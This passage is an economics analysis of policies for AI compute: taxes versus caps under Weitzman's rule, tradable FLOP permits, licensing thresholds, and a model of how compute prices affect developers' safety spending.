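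### Weitzman's rule for choosing a tax or a cap

If a government knew every cost and benefit, it could reach the same quantity of compute with either a tax or a cap. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* compares the two when the government is uncertain about costs. One of its examples is clean air. The equivalent for compute is restraint, meaning compute that companies decide not to build or use. The benefit of restraint is the harm avoided, and its cost is the value that users and suppliers give up.

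Weitzman measures the advantage of a price over a quantity as

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

Here B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit of restraint, which is negative because each further unit of restraint prevents less harm. C″ is the slope of the marginal cost, which is positive because companies give up their least valuable projects first. The variance σ² measures how far the marginal cost may differ from the government's estimate. A tax is better than a cap if Δ is positive and worse if Δ is negative.

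The formula combines two effects of a tax. Companies cut back less when restraint turns out to be expensive and more when it turns out to be cheap, which saves σ²/2C″ on average. But the quantity then misses the government's target, which adds −B″σ²/2(C″)² of harm on average. Under a cap, the quantity is fixed, so neither effect occurs.

Suppose B″ = −2. If C″ = 1, then

Δ = σ²(−2 + 1) / (2 × 1²) = −σ²/2

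and the government should choose a cap. If C″ = 4, then

Δ = σ²(−2 + 4) / (2 × 4²) = +σ²/16

and it should choose a tax.

| C″ | Average saving when companies adjust | Average cost of missing the target | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ²/2 | σ² | −σ²/2 |
| 2 | σ²/4 | σ²/4 | 0 |
| 4 | σ²/8 | σ²/16 | +σ²/16 |

With B″ = −2, a tax can outperform a cap by at most σ²/16, the value in the last row, while the cap's advantage grows without limit as C″ approaches zero. Weitzman observed that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. When capacity is fixed, C″ is very large and Δ is close to zero, because both instruments produce almost the same quantity. The government can then choose on other grounds, such as which is easier to enforce.

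Finance affects the choice through C″, which for compute is the slope of the supply curve plus the steepness of the demand curve. If easier borrowing helps more builders respond to a high price, the supply curve flattens and C″ falls. The same error in the tax then causes a larger error in the quantity. Finance cannot reduce C″ to zero, though, because the steepness of demand remains.

The supply curve from the background section can be used to estimate the size of these errors. If demand has an elasticity of 1, a government that wants to cut capacity by 10% needs a tax of about 88% of the cost of supply when the elasticity of supply, η, is 0.2, but only about 15% when η is 3.

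| Actual supply elasticity η | Cut in capacity from a 15% tax | Cut in capacity from an 88% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 38% |

A government that estimated the elasticity of supply from the 2026 shortage might choose a tax near 88%. If lenders and chip factories then made supply much more elastic, the tax would eventually cut capacity by 38%. Weitzman shows that uncertainty about how strongly producers respond strengthens the case for a cap.

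A fall in interest rates can also offset a tax. The 10% chip tax in the CoreWeave example added about 23 cents to the capital cost of a GPU-hour. If the cost of capital then fell from 8% to about 5.5%, the owner's cost would return to its pre-tax level. A cap would still limit the amount of compute, and cheaper finance would make the permits more valuable.

### Where compute breaks the rule's assumptions

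The rule assumes that surprises about cost and benefit are unrelated. In AI they could easily be related, because a technical breakthrough may make compute both more valuable and more dangerous. Companies would then have the most to gain from expanding just when restraint is most useful, and under a tax they would expand. In Weitzman's extended formula, this favours a cap. In the example with C″ = 4, the tax loses its advantage once the covariance between the two surprises exceeds a quarter of σ².

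Weitzman also treats both curves as nearly straight around the target. This is reasonable only for small surprises, but demand for compute has been far from steady. He further assumes that a unit of the regulated good provides the same benefit over time, but better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of FLOP. A cap set in 2026 would therefore permit more capable models every year unless officials kept lowering it.

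The case for a tax is stronger when there are many producers, because under a single tax rate the companies that can cut back most cheaply make most of the cuts. This effect depends on the companies' costs moving independently. It is probably weak for AI compute, because five companies hold most of the world's supply, buy from the same chip and memory makers and face the same interest rates.

The choice between a tax and a cap also depends on other countries. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) finds that the rule for choosing still works for each government separately if the surprises they face are independent. However, a memory shortage or a new AI model changes the market everywhere at once. A national cap that only moves data centres abroad may also reduce local pollution without making AI any safer.

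Governments can also revise their policies. Pizer and Prest find in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* that permits have an advantage when companies can trade them over time, because today's permit price reflects what companies expect the government to do next. That would be useful for compute, where officials will learn more about the risks. But a lender might find it harder to judge a ten-year loan if the number of permits could change every year.

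The choice between a tax and a limit depends mostly on how harm increases with the amount of computing, which nobody has measured. If each extra data centre adds roughly the same amount of pollution, the marginal benefit of restraint is nearly constant and a tax works well. If danger rises sharply once a training run passes a certain size, the marginal benefit changes steeply around that size and a limit is safer. A government could sensibly tax electricity and restrict the largest training runs at the same time.

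### Tradable permits

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system in which the government issues allowances for floating-point operations (FLOP) and companies can sell those they do not need. They want to cut emissions and help universities and small companies, which could earn money by using compute efficiently. They prove that, in their model, the system reduces the computation companies use to run AI.

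The effects of a cap depend heavily on who receives the allowances. Under grandfathering, each company receives allowances for a share of its past use. At 90%, a cloud firm that used 1,000 units receives allowances for 900, while a start-up with no past use receives none and has to buy all of its allowances from rivals.

Benchmarking ties allowances to output instead. Suppose two companies each answer 100 queries, one using 8 units of compute per query and the other 12. If the benchmark is 9 units per query, each company receives 900 allowances. The efficient company needs 800 and can sell 100. Its competitor needs 1,200, so even after buying those 100 it must cut its use by 200 units. Benchmarking therefore rewards efficiency, but it doesn't limit total compute, because companies that double their queries also receive twice as many allowances.

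A strict cap would make permits valuable enough to affect borrowing. In the background example, a cap that cut capacity by 10% when η was 0.2 made a permit worth about 52% of the original price. At October's H100 rent of $2.74, that is about $1.42 per GPU-hour, or $870 million a year for a neocloud with 100,000 chips busy 70% of the time. Lenders would want a claim on the permits as well as the chips. If the government auctioned the permits, a neocloud would also need to raise the money to buy them.

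Trading can also shift compute to riskier uses. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas can be better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A FLOP used in a hospital and a FLOP used in an advanced training run differ greatly in their potential for harm. If a hospital sold its permits to an AI lab, total compute would stay the same but the danger might increase.

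### Licences and training thresholds

A licensing requirement can target the most dangerous projects. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop advanced general-purpose AI to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Lawmakers could base the requirement on training compute, because developers can estimate it before training starts.

Existing laws use such thresholds to impose duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶. Depending on the law, developers above these thresholds must assess risks, publish safety frameworks or report serious incidents. They do not need permission to train, and none of the laws limits how much compute they may buy. A federal bill, S.5054, would similarly make data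 centres of 25 megawatts or more disclose their water and electricity use, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

Many companies could reach these thresholds. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours, or $19 million at October's rent. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours and costs $190 million. A developer with 100,000 H100s could finish it in a month. If training above a fixed threshold required a licence, more developers would need one each year as chips got cheaper.

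Cloud firms could check whether their customers comply. Irwin and colleagues would use them to audit a token tax, and note that the largest ones already record how much compute their customers use and whether it is for training or running models. A cloud firm could also stop an unlicensed customer before it reached the threshold, but the customer might split its work between several clouds. Google and Amazon also train their own models, and because Irwin and colleagues would apply the same audit rules to such companies, they would be auditing themselves.

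Training thresholds also miss part of the risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing compute rules focus on training and typically don't account for inference. A developer that stays under the threshold can still make its model more capable by giving it more compute for each task.

Price decides who gets compute below a licensing threshold, but a developer above it needs permission even if it offers to pay more. A lender would probably worry less about such a licence than about an export licence, because if officials refused a training run, the chips would already be installed and their owner could rent them out for other work. The loss would be larger if the owner had designed the cluster, at great expense, for a single huge run.

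A tax may nevertheless be easier to pass in the United States. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can approve major tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws can face a filibuster. A government worried about dangerous training runs might therefore adopt a policy better suited to raising revenue than to preventing them.

### What a higher compute price does to safety

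A tax on compute might not make AI development safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a competition between developers to build a new AI system. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning, and more safety work lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt every developer.

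Leaving out constants, performance p and safety s are

p = X_p^β

s = X_s^α / p^θ

where X_p and X_s are the compute spent on performance and safety. The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s).

When the developers are identical, a higher compute price increases safety only if θ > α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1. Suppose also that a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and that a higher price makes it halve its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, that chance rises to about 93%, because a weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, it falls to about 88%, because the lost safety work outweighs the benefit of a weaker system. In the full model, developers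 also change how they divide their compute, but the threshold is the same.

Nobody knows the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that language models become more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grow, which would be a reason to doubt that expensive compute makes AI safer. But that finding concerned the answers of much weaker models, and an AI agent can cause harm in many ways besides giving harmful answers.

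In the model, a very large subsidy for a single developer makes a disaster unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger, since rivals may neglect safety to keep up. Even subsidizing a more careful developer can increase the danger if it is only slightly more careful than its rivals.

Differences in borrowing costs work like small subsidies. In the CoreWeave example, an owner with an 8% cost of capital paid 22% less per GPU-hour than one at 16%. The model's illustrations use a discount of 50%, and a developer would need a far larger one to discourage its rivals completely. So cheap credit gives one lab a modest advantage, which could make things better or worse.

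These results come from a simple model in which developers choose once, nobody joins or leaves the race, and compute is the only input. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically for many values but did not prove them. In a summary for general readers, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing compute prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. A government that taxes compute could offer this discount as a rebate. A developer that failed the audit could still train its model but would pay the full rate.
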